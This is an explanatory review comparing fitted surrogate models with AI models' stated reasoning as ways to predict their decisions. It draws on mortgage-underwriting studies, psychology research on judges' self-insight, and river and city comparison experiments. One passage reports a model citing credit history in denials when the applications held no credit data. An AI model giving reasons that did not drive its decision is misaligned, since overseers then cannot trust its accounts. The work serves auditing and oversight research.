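# Predicting an AI model's decisions: simple surrogate models compared with the model's stated reasoning

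## What is being compared and how predictions are scored

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make or support decisions about loans, diagnoses and job applicants. People who supervise or regulate such a system want to predict its decisions in new cases, and they have two practical ways to do so. They can fit a small, readable statistical model, called a *surrogate*, to the system's past decisions, or they can work out what the system's own account of its reasons implies for the next case. The system being predicted is the *target model*, and its *stated reasoning* is any text it produces about why it decides as it does.

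In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four open language models real American mortgage applications and instructed each to act as an underwriting assistant. An application listed the applicant's income, the loan amount, the ratio of debts to income, the ratio of the loan to the value of the house, and the purpose and type of loan. It also gave the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and its income relative to the metropolitan area. Each of these facts is a *cue*, a feature of the input that may influence the decision. The model approved or denied the application on the first line of its answer and, for a denial, picked from nine standard reason codes, such as "credit history" or "collateral", on the second.

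Suppose an analyst has a thousand such answers and must predict the next one. The first method is to find a formula that reproduces the recorded decisions from the cues, then apply it to the new applicant's figures. The second method uses the model's stated reasons. If the stated reason for denying an earlier applicant was a high debt-to-income ratio, the analyst predicts that the model will also deny a new applicant with an equally high ratio.

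### Kinds of surrogate

The plainest surrogate is a regression, which gives each cue a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no decision the usual form is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the target model approves, the x's are the cues, and the b's are the numbers that best fit the past decisions. The surrogate predicts "approve" when p is above one half. A fitted b is a *revealed weight*, the influence of a cue estimated from the target model's decisions. A *stated weight* is the influence that the target model reports.

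A decision tree instead applies a sequence of tests. It might deny a loan if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above 43%, and otherwise check whether the loan is above 95% of the house's value. A rule list puts similar conditions in a single chain, which is read from the top until one applies. Both can capture patterns that a plain weighted sum misses, such as a large loan counting against an applicant only when income is low.

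Surrogate models are older than language models. TREPAN, a program from the mid-1990s, extracted decision trees from neural networks. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes how it queries the opaque model with many inputs, records the answers and fits a tree to them. The surrogate is trained on the target model's outputs instead of the true labels used in ordinary machine learning. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that methods for building optimal trees and rule lists carry over directly with this substitution. An analyst who has no record of the model's past decisions can generate one. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) simulates a varied set of patients, asks the language model about each one, and fits one statistical formula to the replies.

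Two other predictors are less readable. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier whose inputs are a long list of numbers representing the application, often a language model's internal activations as it processes the text. The classifier is simple, but its weights are hard to interpret because they apply to dimensions that have no names. *Behavioural cloning* trains a second model, sometimes a large one, to copy the first model's recorded actions, which produces a predictor that isn't readable at all.

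### From stated reasoning to a prediction

Stated reasoning also comes in several forms. A *chain of thought* is the text that a model writes before its final answer. An explanation may also accompany the answer, as the reason codes do in the mortgage task. In *LAMP* (2025), the model lists the factors behind a classification and gives each an importance weight. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked for both a brief explanation of each estimate of whether a borrower would repay and a general verdict on whether each cue helps an application, hurts it or makes no difference.

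None of this is yet a prediction. Researchers have three ways of making it one.

The first puts reported weights into a formula. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models score from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute was in a choice between options A and B. The researchers counted a score as positive if the attribute favoured A and negative if it favoured B, and the sign of the total was the predicted choice. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead asked models how much worse one kind of error is than another, which a standard formula combines with the probability of each outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model reports that a bad loan costs four times as much as turning away a good customer. It should then deny a loan whenever four times the chance of default exceeds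 the chance of repayment, which happens above a 20% risk of default. If its decisions actually switch from approval to denial at 40%, they imply a cost ratio of only 1.5. This revealed weight is lower than the stated weight of 4, and the two weights predict opposite decisions for every applicant whose risk lies between 20% and 40%.

A second way is to apply a stated rule mechanically. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their safety policy for 45 categories of harmful request. A separate language model sorted the answers into types, such as refusing everything in the category or refusing unless the request serves some named purpose, and fixed logic turned each type into predictions for test prompts. Averaged over categories, the predictions matched behaviour 24.5% of the time for Llama-3.3-70B and 80% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Mittal excluded from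 the score the 13 categories in which o4-mini's policy was too vague to test, along with any prompt on which a stated rule gave no clear answer. These exclusions are reasonable in an audit of consistency, but they would overstate the rule's accuracy in a comparison with a surrogate, which always produces an answer. That comparison would need some fallback guess for the excluded cases.

Finally, a reader can use the model's explanation to guess its other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it also answers yes for penguins. The penguin question is a *counterfactual*, an altered version of the input, and *simulatability* is how well an observer with the explanation predicts the model's answers to such related inputs. Chen and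 colleagues found that such inferences were often wrong for the models of the time, including GPT-4, and that an explanation's plausibility did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's answers.

The reader may be a person or another language model. Either already knows things about the world and could have guessed the penguin answer from the eagle answer alone. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore had readers predict twice, first with only the target model's earlier answer and then with its explanation as well. Only the difference between the two scores measures how much the explanation helped.

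Each of these conversions can fail for reasons that have little to do with the stated reasoning. The formula may combine good weights badly, the sorting model may misread a policy, or the reader may be careless. But sometimes the stated reasoning is clearly at fault. Agarwal and colleagues report that Llama-Open-Finance-8B, one of the four models in the mortgage study, cited credit history in about half of its denials for majority-Black neighbourhoods in Georgia. The applications contained no credit information, so no reader could apply that reason to the next applicant.

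### The decision, its correctness and its causes

Predicting what a model will decide is a separate task from judging whether it decides well. A surrogate that perfectly predicts a biased underwriter will reproduce its bias. In the mortgage data, real lenders had denied every application in the pool, so a predictor of the lenders would always answer "deny". Llama-3.1-8B denied only 54.7% of the applications from majority-Hispanic areas of New York, and 34.0% of the same applications after the researchers swapped in the figures of a matched majority-White area. An accurate predictor of Llama has to reproduce both its leniency relative to the lenders and its response to the neighbourhood.

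Published comparisons can easily be mistaken for tests of how well one model predicts another. AlMarri and colleagues compared language models with LightGBM, a standard machine-learning program. LightGBM scored 0.73 and the best language model 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But they had trained LightGBM to predict whether borrowers repaid, so its score doesn't measure how well it would have predicted the language models' decisions. Two forecasters who are each right 80% of the time can disagree in 40% of cases if they err on different applicants. For this reason, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets separate tests for a simple rule meant to stand in for a model. The rule's accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's, and its answers must also agree with the model's case by case.

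Identifying the causes of a model's decisions is harder still. If heavily indebted applicants also tend to request large loans, a tree may split on loan size even though the target model responds to debt. The tree's predictions will stay accurate as long as debt and loan size remain correlated. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, in which one language model stands in for another. They deleted sentences from a prompt one at a time and measured how much each deletion changed the model's answer. Across eleven models on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the typical pair shared about 72% of the variation in their answers but only 45% of the variation in their responses to deletions. Part of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. Freedman and Toni therefore describe their own regression as a reconstruction, "not as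 direct access to ground truth".

Stated reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what drove the decision. Since nobody can observe that directly, researchers often test prediction instead. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) counts an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide range of new examples, and Mayne and colleagues require that it help an observer predict that behaviour. These tests are sensible, but an explanation could pass them by naming a cue that merely accompanies the real one, as a decision tree could.

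### Fidelity, baseline and ceiling

The basic score for a surrogate is *fidelity*, the share of decisions on which it agrees with the target model. It must be measured on *held-out decisions*, which were not used to fit the surrogate. A large enough tree can match the target model's decision on every past applicant yet predict new ones badly, a failure known as overfitting. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the standard precaution of splitting the data into a training set and a test set or, where data are scarce, into several parts that are each used in turn as the test set. Predictions from stated reasoning need no fitting, but they are scored on the same held-out decisions.

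Whether a fidelity of 88% is good depends on how unevenly the decisions are split. If the target model approves 88% of all applicants, a predictor that always answers "approve" also scores 88%. Any comparison of predictors should include this *majority baseline* as the minimum score to beat.

Prediction accuracy also has a ceiling, because a target model does not always repeat its own answer. An LLM generates text by drawing one fragment at a time from a probability distribution. When the temperature setting is 0, it always takes the most likely fragment, which should make its output repeatable, but on commercial servers the output still varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process requests in batches. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. The order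 changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The lab obtained 80 different texts from 1,000 runs at temperature 0, according to *GYROval* (2026). Many such differences will be only in wording. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the variation negligible where a fragment's probability is close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, which suggests that clear-cut applicants get the same decision every time, while decisions on borderline applicants change between runs.

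The *noise ceiling* is the best accuracy any predictor could reach under these conditions. To estimate it, Mayne and colleagues repeatedly asked two of their target models the same questions and scored an imaginary predictor that always names the model's most frequent answer to each question.

Liang discusses a second limit for predictors that see only some of the input. With enough repeated observations, a table listing the best guess for each combination of cues shows how well any rule based on those cues could do. If applicants also write a letter that the analyst's spreadsheet omits, this limit may be well below the noise ceiling. No formula using only the spreadsheet's cues can close that gap, so the analyst needs another cue.

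### A worked example

In an invented example, a target model decides on 200 held-out loan applications and approves 140, so the majority baseline is 70%. In 160 cases it gives the same answer every time it is asked. In the other 40 it gives its more common answer 60% of the time. The best possible predictor would therefore get 160 + 24 = 184 right on average, a noise ceiling of 92%. Asking the model about every case twice and counting matches would give a lower figure, 90.4%, because either answer can be the less common one. A decision tree predicts 176 decisions correctly, or 88%, and a reader of the model's explanations predicts 160, or 80%.

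The useful comparison is the share of the achievable gain, meaning the improvement on the baseline divided by the distance from baseline to ceiling:

- tree: (88 − 70) / (92 − 70) = 18/22, or 82%
- reader: (80 − 70) / (92 − 70) = 10/22, or 45%

Economists call this quantity completeness, and *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calculates it from a theory's errors instead of a surrogate's. The normalised simulatability gain of Mayne and colleagues is similar, with the reader's accuracy before seeing the explanation as the floor and 100% as the ceiling. Cohen's kappa makes a different correction, discounting the agreement that two sets of answers would show by chance. If the tree and the model each approve 70% of applicants, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, so their actual agreement of 88% gives a kappa of (88 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 0.71. This is below the 0.8 that *A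 Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* requires.

The analyst can check whether the tree's eight-point lead is more than luck by comparing the two predictors case by case, since both were tested on the same 200 applications.

| | Reader right | Reader wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree right | 150 | 26 | 176 |
| Tree wrong | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The tree and the reader are both right or both wrong in 164 cases, so those cases can't show which predicts better. In the other 36, only the tree is right in 26 and only the reader in 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.1% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Agarwal and colleagues use to compare the model's decisions on the two versions of each mortgage application. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that pairing results on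 the same question keeps information that two separate averages lose. Here the margin of error on the tree's eight-point lead is about 5.8 points with pairing, and 7.1 if the scores are treated as coming from separate sets of applicants.

The ten cases that only the reader gets right may show that the explanations contain information the tree lacks. Some are probably luck, since a combined predictor that got all ten right would score 186, above the ceiling.

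A surrogate draws on many decisions, while an explanation often comes from one. This difference affects all the evidence on this subject and limits what we can conclude from a comparison such as 82% against 45%. The tree in the example was fitted to a thousand earlier decisions, but the reader has only one explained decision about a similar applicant. Freedman and Toni fitted each of their regressions to 4,800 responses and compared the result with a one-line reply naming the most important attribute. When a surrogate predicts better under these conditions, this may be due more to its extra data than to any defect in the explanation. Researchers can address this by showing the reader past decisions too, or by fitting the surrogate to 10, then 50, then 200 decisions to find how many it needs to outperform the reader. The comparison is also fairer when the target model reports general weights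 or a general policy, because such a report is meant to cover every decision, as the fitted weights are.

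## Human experts: statistical models of judges against the judges' own accounts

Psychologists were comparing fitted formulas with people's own accounts decades before language models existed. They worried partly about training. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) retells the story of a radiologist, known for accurate diagnoses, who had to explain why a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour and answered, "Because it looks like it!" Other experts list dozens of factors with an elaborate rationale for each, and a trainee cannot tell which of them the expert really uses.

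Psychologists developed a method called *policy capturing*. The researcher describes many cases using the same set of cues, the judge rates every case, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings. The fitted regression is a surrogate model of the judge. Afterwards the judge reports how much each cue counted, for instance by dividing 100 points among the cues, and the researcher compares these stated weights with the fitted ones. Invented cases have an advantage over real ones because the researcher can vary the cues independently, which keeps the regression from attributing one cue's influence to another that usually occurs with it.

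### Stockbrokers and their weights

Slovic's subjects were two young brokers, each with about three years' experience. Broker A chose 11 items from Standard & Poor's company reports, which he said was the fewest he could comfortably use to make a recommendation. They included dividend yield, near-term prospects and price-to-earnings ratio. Slovic reduced each item to two values, such as good or poor. All possible combinations would have made 2,048 companies, so he used a balanced subset of 128. The brokers rated these at home over three weeks, on a scale from 1 (strongly advise against buying) to 9 (strongly advise buying).

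When a cue has two values, its revealed weight is the difference between the average ratings for each value. Broker A gave companies with poor near-term prospects an average rating of 4.53 and those with good prospects 6.70, so the weight of that cue is 2.17 points. Only six of his 11 cues had a statistically significant effect on their own, and four others mattered only in combination with other cues. Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings had a correlation of just 0.32.

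Each broker then divided 100 points among the cues. Broker A's points came extremely close to the computed weights, and Broker B's were less accurate. But this result depends on the measure of importance. Slovic also calculated the share of the variation in ratings that each cue explained, which amounts to squaring the weights. Both brokers' reports were far off on this measure. For Broker A, near-term prospects mattered five times as much as the past year's performance according to the weights, and about 26 times as much according to the share of variation. Slovic preferred the weights, partly because experts ought to have some insight into how they weight cues. That may be a sensible reason for choosing a measure, but it assumes that the brokers have insight, so the close match can no longer count as evidence that they do.

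Two brokers are too few to generalise from. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman reported another experiment of this kind in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972), and asked readers to treat it as an illustration of the method because its sample of people and cases was limited.

In 1971 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared reported with computed weights, mostly for stockbrokers and for clinical psychologists reading personality-test scores. They concluded that the studies "all found serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights". Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, accepted this assessment but were struck that almost all the studies also found some correspondence. More recent work is consistent with both observations. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), a study of how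 parents choose schools, correlations between weights obtained in different ways, such as by self-report and from choices, are typically between 0.40 and 0.70.

For someone who wants to predict decisions, a discrepancy in weights can matter much less than it seems to. Suppose, in an invented case, that a judge's fitted weights on three cues are 50, 30 and 20, while the judge reports 30, 35 and 35. The report puts the most important cue last, and the two sets of weights correlate at −0.94. If the cues are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the scores that the two sets give to new cases is the sum of the products of the weights, divided by the lengths of the two lists of weights:

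(50×30 + 30×35 + 20×35) / (√3800 × √3350) = 0.91

The two formulas would rank most cases similarly, because both weight the same three cues in the same direction. A low correlation between stated and revealed weights therefore doesn't show that the stated weights predict badly. Testing that requires using the stated weights to predict held-out decisions.

### Reasons that an outsider could have supplied

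Nisbett and Wilson made a more radical claim, that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

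People also credited influences that had no detectable effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions omitted a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

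Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause such a response. An outsider can make the same judgment, which gave them a way to test the idea. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each of these five factors had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from one-line summaries.

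| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where it is common knowledge what should count. The observers did just as well on intelligence, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

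That standard has held up better than the data behind it. Each correlation in the table is based on five facts, and with five points even a correlation of 0.85 could be chance, so the low figures can't establish that people knew nothing. The correlations also compare averages across readers, which would hide self-knowledge if one reader cared about credentials, another cared about looks, and each knew it. Critics who reanalysed the experiment concluded that it does show some introspective access. In the stocking experiment, a shopper who named the weave as the reason may have been partly right, since position could have tipped a choice that also depended on other things. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge this and say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

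Nisbett and Wilson applied the same standard to the brokers and clinicians. These professionals learn formal rules about which indicators matter, so they could report roughly correct weights from their training without observing themselves. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed also asking for the weights before the judge sees any cases, or asking what weights a colleague would use. Only the improvement in prediction over these answers would count as self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they had readers predict a language model's answers with and without its explanation.

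### Recognising a policy and reporting it

Dividing 100 points among 11 cues is an unfamiliar task, and people might know more about their own policies than they can express this way. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tested this in papers published in 1989 and 1992. They asked people to pick out their own fitted policy from a set that included other people's. Many could, although someone with no knowledge of their own weights would pick correctly from ten policies only one time in ten. Part of the earlier failure therefore probably came from how researchers had asked the question, which can also happen with language models.

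Recognition is an easier test than reporting, though. A person who remembers caring unusually much about one cue can find the right policy without knowing the other weights. Some people also fail the test for reasons unrelated to the fitted model. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test with 32 British family doctors, who were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones fitted to their prescriptions. A doctor who can't recognise their own statement may be having trouble with the format or with memory. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such research compares a policy inferred statistically with one elicited from the judge. An error in either can look like a lack of self-knowledge.

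Statistical models of judges can mislead when people don't decide by adding up weighted cues. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s went wrong by assuming that everyone decides this way. In their experiments, Americans made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with each option described by nine attributes. They then reported how they had weighted the attributes and what method they had used to choose. The researchers fitted seven possible methods to each person's choices. The standard weighted sum was the best fit for only 40% of participants. The others took shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute.

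When the fitted method was matched to the person, the weights people reported correlated with those revealed by their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving such people out lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also applied a version of Nisbett and Wilson's standard by showing other participants all of one person's choices and paying them for accurate estimates of that person's weights. These observers were less accurate than the choosers.

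This is much better evidence of self-knowledge than the older studies contain, at least for everyday choices that depend on personal taste. It doesn't settle whether self-reports or fitted models predict choices better, because Morris and colleagues scored the reports against the fitted weights. A report that differed from the regression counted as wrong, even if the error was in the regression.

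### A few cues or many

Participants in these experiments knew less about how they had combined the attributes than about how much weight they had given each one. Their reports of which shortcuts they had used were only weakly related to the shortcuts researchers inferred. Researchers have also found it harder to establish how a judge combines cues than how much weight the judge gives them, as a dispute about courts illustrates.

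A 2003 study by the psychologist Mandeep Dhami compared two models for predicting magistrates' bail decisions in two London courts. One weighted many cues and added them up. The other, called the matching heuristic, checked a few cues in order and stopped at the first that pointed towards a restrictive decision. In one court it used only three cues: whether the prosecution had opposed unconditional bail, whether an earlier court had imposed conditions or custody, and whether the police had done so. The matching heuristic predicted decisions better than the weighted sum, which suggests that the magistrates were largely following what others had already asked for or decided. English law directs them to consider, among other things, the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence, and the defendant's record and ties to the community. However, the study compared only these two surrogate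 models and did not use the magistrates' own accounts to make predictions.

Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, ran a similar comparison on 639 archived traffic-court cases and did not reproduce this result. They let each type of model use its best number of cues, tried several ways of ordering and weighting them, and tested the models on cases not used for fitting. Sentencing drivers is a different task from granting bail, so the London finding may still hold for London. But the outcome of such a comparison can also depend on how the researcher sets up the losing formula. A weighted sum that gives each of the three London cues 1 point if it is unfavourable and 0 otherwise, and refuses unconditional bail whenever the total is at least 1, makes exactly the same decisions as the three-step rule. No one could therefore tell from the decisions alone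 whether a magistrate stopped at the first unfavourable cue or considered all three.

Hoffman (1960) warned of this problem in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, when policy capturing was new. A paramorph is a mineral whose crystal structure has changed while its chemical composition has stayed the same. Similarly, a formula can reproduce a clinician's judgements even though the clinician's thinking is structured differently. This difference would have been easy to overlook in Slovic's brokers. Broker A, for example, treated a high dividend yield as a good sign when profit margins were falling and as a bad sign when they were rising, which a weighted sum of the separate cues can't represent. Yet the separate effects of the cues accounted for about 72% of the variation in his ratings, and all the interactions between cues for only another 7%. When Slovic showed him a graph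 of this pattern, he readily explained that a high yield makes up for poor earnings but suggests that a growing company is investing too little. The explanation is plausible, but he gave it after seeing the pattern, so it can't show that he had reasoned this way while rating the companies.

### Models that outperform the people they copy

The best-known result from this research is about how accurately the models diagnose patients, rather than how well they predict the judges' decisions. Twenty-nine clinicians had used personality-test scores to tell psychotic from neurotic patients in 861 cases. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. The formulas diagnosed slightly better on average than the clinicians. Their average correlation with the true diagnosis was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians.

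Such a formula can improve on its source because it applies the clinician's weights in the same way every time, while the clinician is sometimes tired or distracted. If everything that the formula misses is random error, then:

clinician's correlation with the truth = formula's correlation with the truth × formula's correlation with the clinician

If a formula correlates at 0.40 with the true diagnosis and at 0.80 with the clinician's judgements, those judgements would correlate with the true diagnosis at 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. If the formula reproduced every judgement perfectly, the 0.80 would become 1 and the formula's advantage would disappear. Goldberg's formulas could beat the clinicians at diagnosis only by sometimes disagreeing with them, and each disagreement counts as an error when the aim is to predict the clinician.

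## Comparing rivers and cities: three surface cues against the model's own numbers

Policy capturing compares fitted weights with reported ones. A different comparison is possible when someone's factual beliefs imply an answer to a question. For example, a person who believes that the Nile is 6,650 km long and the Danube 2,850 km should say that the Nile is longer. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used such questions to compare two ways of predicting a language model's choices. One predicts the choice from the lengths that the model itself gives for the two rivers. The other is a surrogate that has no information about length and uses only superficial features of the question.

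They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. The models range in size from about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

### Twelve questions about each pair

The researchers built ten datasets from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Seven have about 1,000 entries each and cover the heights of buildings, populations of cities, elevations of mountains, follower counts of famous people, lengths of rivers, capacities of stadiums and enrolments of universities. The other three cover the populations of 196 countries, the atomic numbers of 118 elements and the hotness of 45 chilli peppers. The researchers compared each entry with two others, one picked at random from the lower half of the values and one from the upper half, so that some comparisons would be close and others easy.

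Since a model's answer can depend on the wording, the researchers asked about each pair in six phrasings, three for the larger entry and three for the smaller. They used each phrasing with the entries in both orders, making twelve prompts per pair. The countries alone produced 196 × 2 × 12 = 4,704 questions. In separate prompts, the researchers asked for each entry's value in three wordings and kept the answer the model generated with the most confidence.

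Ranking the two items in each pair by the model's own numbers gave the right answer much more often than asking the model to compare them directly. The smallest models' direct answers were barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave numbers that ranked the items more accurately than much bigger models' numbers did, but they made more mistakes than those models in direct comparisons. A lack of knowledge therefore can't explain those mistakes.

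Two details of the method may exaggerate this gap. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers' program kept the one closest to the true value. This was meant to discard stray years and alternative units, but it also makes the stated numbers look more accurate. The researchers also asked for each city's metropolitan population, but in the comparison questions they asked only which city had the larger population. A model could answer both questions correctly and still appear to contradict itself.

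### Separating the cues from knowledge

Lehmann and colleagues examined three surface cues. Popularity is based on how often people view web pages about the river or city. Mention order is which name comes first in the question. Word association measures whether a name is closer to words such as "largest" and "crowded" or to ones such as "smallest" and "remote". It uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. By this measure Palermo seems bigger than Islamabad, which has almost three times as many inhabitants.

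These cues can favour the same answer as real knowledge. The more popular country is also the more populous one in 68% of the country pairs, so a model that picks it may be responding to its fame or may know its population. To separate these explanations, the researchers labelled every question by whether popularity, order, word association and the model's own numbers each favoured the correct entry. These four yes-or-no labels have 16 combinations, and the researchers kept the same number of questions from each. They could keep only as many as the rarest combination contained, so they had to discard most of the data. For Llama3-8B, 4,224 of 18,237 river questions remained.

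In this balanced subset, each cue favours the right answer half the time, regardless of the other three. The researchers could therefore measure a cue's effect by dividing a model's accuracy when the cue favours the right answer by its accuracy when the cue favours the wrong one. For order, this ratio was almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, as if the model were right 66% of the time when the larger entry was in the position the model tended to choose and 33% otherwise. Order was the strongest surface cue in every model, and in most of the small and mid-sized ones it also had more effect than the model's own numbers. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. For the model's own numbers, the ratio reached about 1.5 in the largest models. Balancing can't rule out unmeasured influences, but the effect of order is hard to attribute to anything else because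 each pair appeared in both orders.

### A surrogate with two inputs

The surrogate is a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × popularity + b₂ × association

Here p is the probability that the model names the first entry. Each cue equals 1 if it favours the first entry and 0 if it favours the second. The intercept b₀ accounts for any preference for a position. In an invented example, b₀ is −1.0, b₁ is 0.8 and b₂ is 0.4. If both cues favour the first entry, the sum is 0.2 and p is 0.55, so the surrogate predicts the first entry. In every other case the sum is negative and it predicts the second. If the model had no preference for either position, the intercept would be −0.6, and swapping the entries would change p to 1 − p.

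The surrogate has two yes-or-no inputs, so it amounts to a four-row table that gives the same prediction for every pair of rivers with the same cues. Lehmann and colleagues fitted a separate version for each model, dataset and phrasing, and tested each with five-fold cross-validation, holding out each fifth of the questions in turn. The surrogate's accuracy in predicting the models' choices was as follows:

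| Target model | Rivers | Cities | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| OLMo2-1B | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70% | 66% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 69% | 67% |
| OLMo2-7B | 67% | 75% | 70% |
| Llama3-8B | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 69% | 66% |
| Mistral-24B | 64% | 66% | 64% |
| OLMo2-32B | 64% | 68% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 68% | 65% |

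For the smallest models, the surrogate predicted choices better than the models' own numbers did. But it was right only about 60% of the time for the two 1-billion-parameter models, so neither method predicted their choices well. For larger models, the numbers were the better predictor because the models' choices agreed with them more often. The surrogate remained competitive, and it was about as accurate for the 32-billion-parameter models as for most of the others.

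The surrogate's intercept also lets it account for the model's tendency to favor one position, which the stated numbers can't do. If a model names the second entry in 65% of its answers, the intercept alone can predict 65% of them correctly. The model's numbers imply the same winner whichever name comes first. If the model's answer changes with the order in 40% of pairs, the numbers must give the wrong prediction for one of the two orders in each of those pairs, so their accuracy can't exceed 80%. A fairer test would also give the numbers an intercept for order.

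### Sorting the choices into four cases

Lehmann and colleagues then sorted every choice by whether it agreed with the model's own numbers, the surrogate, both or neither. The pairs in this table are from their paper, but the predictions and choices are invented to show how the sorting works.

| Case | Question | Model's numbers imply | Surrogate predicts | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | Is the Bega River or the Mystic River longer? | Bega | Mystic | Bega |
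| Both | Is the Nile or the Danube longer? | Nile | Nile | Nile |
| Cues only | Does Palermo or Islamabad have more people? | Islamabad | Palermo | Palermo |
| Neither | Is the Danube or the Rhine longer? | Danube | Danube | Rhine |

Small models such as Llama3-1B followed only the cues more often than they followed only the numbers, and large models did the reverse. Choices that matched neither predictor were rare, which the researchers take as a sign that they had missed little. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with two options, any choice must match one of the predictors whenever they disagree. If they disagree on half the questions, a model that chose at random would match at least one predictor 75% of the time.

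When both predictors agree with the choice, either could explain it. The researchers therefore asked those questions again with the names swapped, which reverses the order cue and leaves the other cues unchanged. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B often switched their answers as the surrogate predicted, so order had probably decided the original choice. In almost all models, about 30% of these choices stayed the same even though the surrogate now predicted the opposite. This test gives stronger evidence than a good fit because the researchers changed the cue and observed the result.

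The sorting also shows that large models followed their stated numbers mainly when the two values were far apart. For 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the values was on average 0.79 standard deviations larger in the numbers-only cases than in the cues-only cases. For 1-billion-parameter models, it was only 0.04 larger. The numbers in the cues-only cases also tended to be less accurate and to vary more between wordings. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that larger models choose between two strategies, relying on their knowledge when it is dependable. A simpler explanation is that a model's estimates vary between prompts, which would reverse close comparisons more often than clear ones. Either way, the stated numbers are more useful for predicting a model's choice when they are far apart.

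Surrogates can be less accurate on close comparisons too. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied questions that state both quantities, so the model doesn't need to recall them. For lengths in metric units, a regression on a large set of heuristics explained 89% of the variation in answers overall, but 69% on examples near the boundary between the two answers.

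### What written reasoning changed

The three Qwen3 models can write a chain of thought before answering. When Lehmann and colleagues let them do so, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, and agreement with the models' own numbers rose by nearly as much. The effects of all three surface cues became negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, but order remained decisive in the smallest model.

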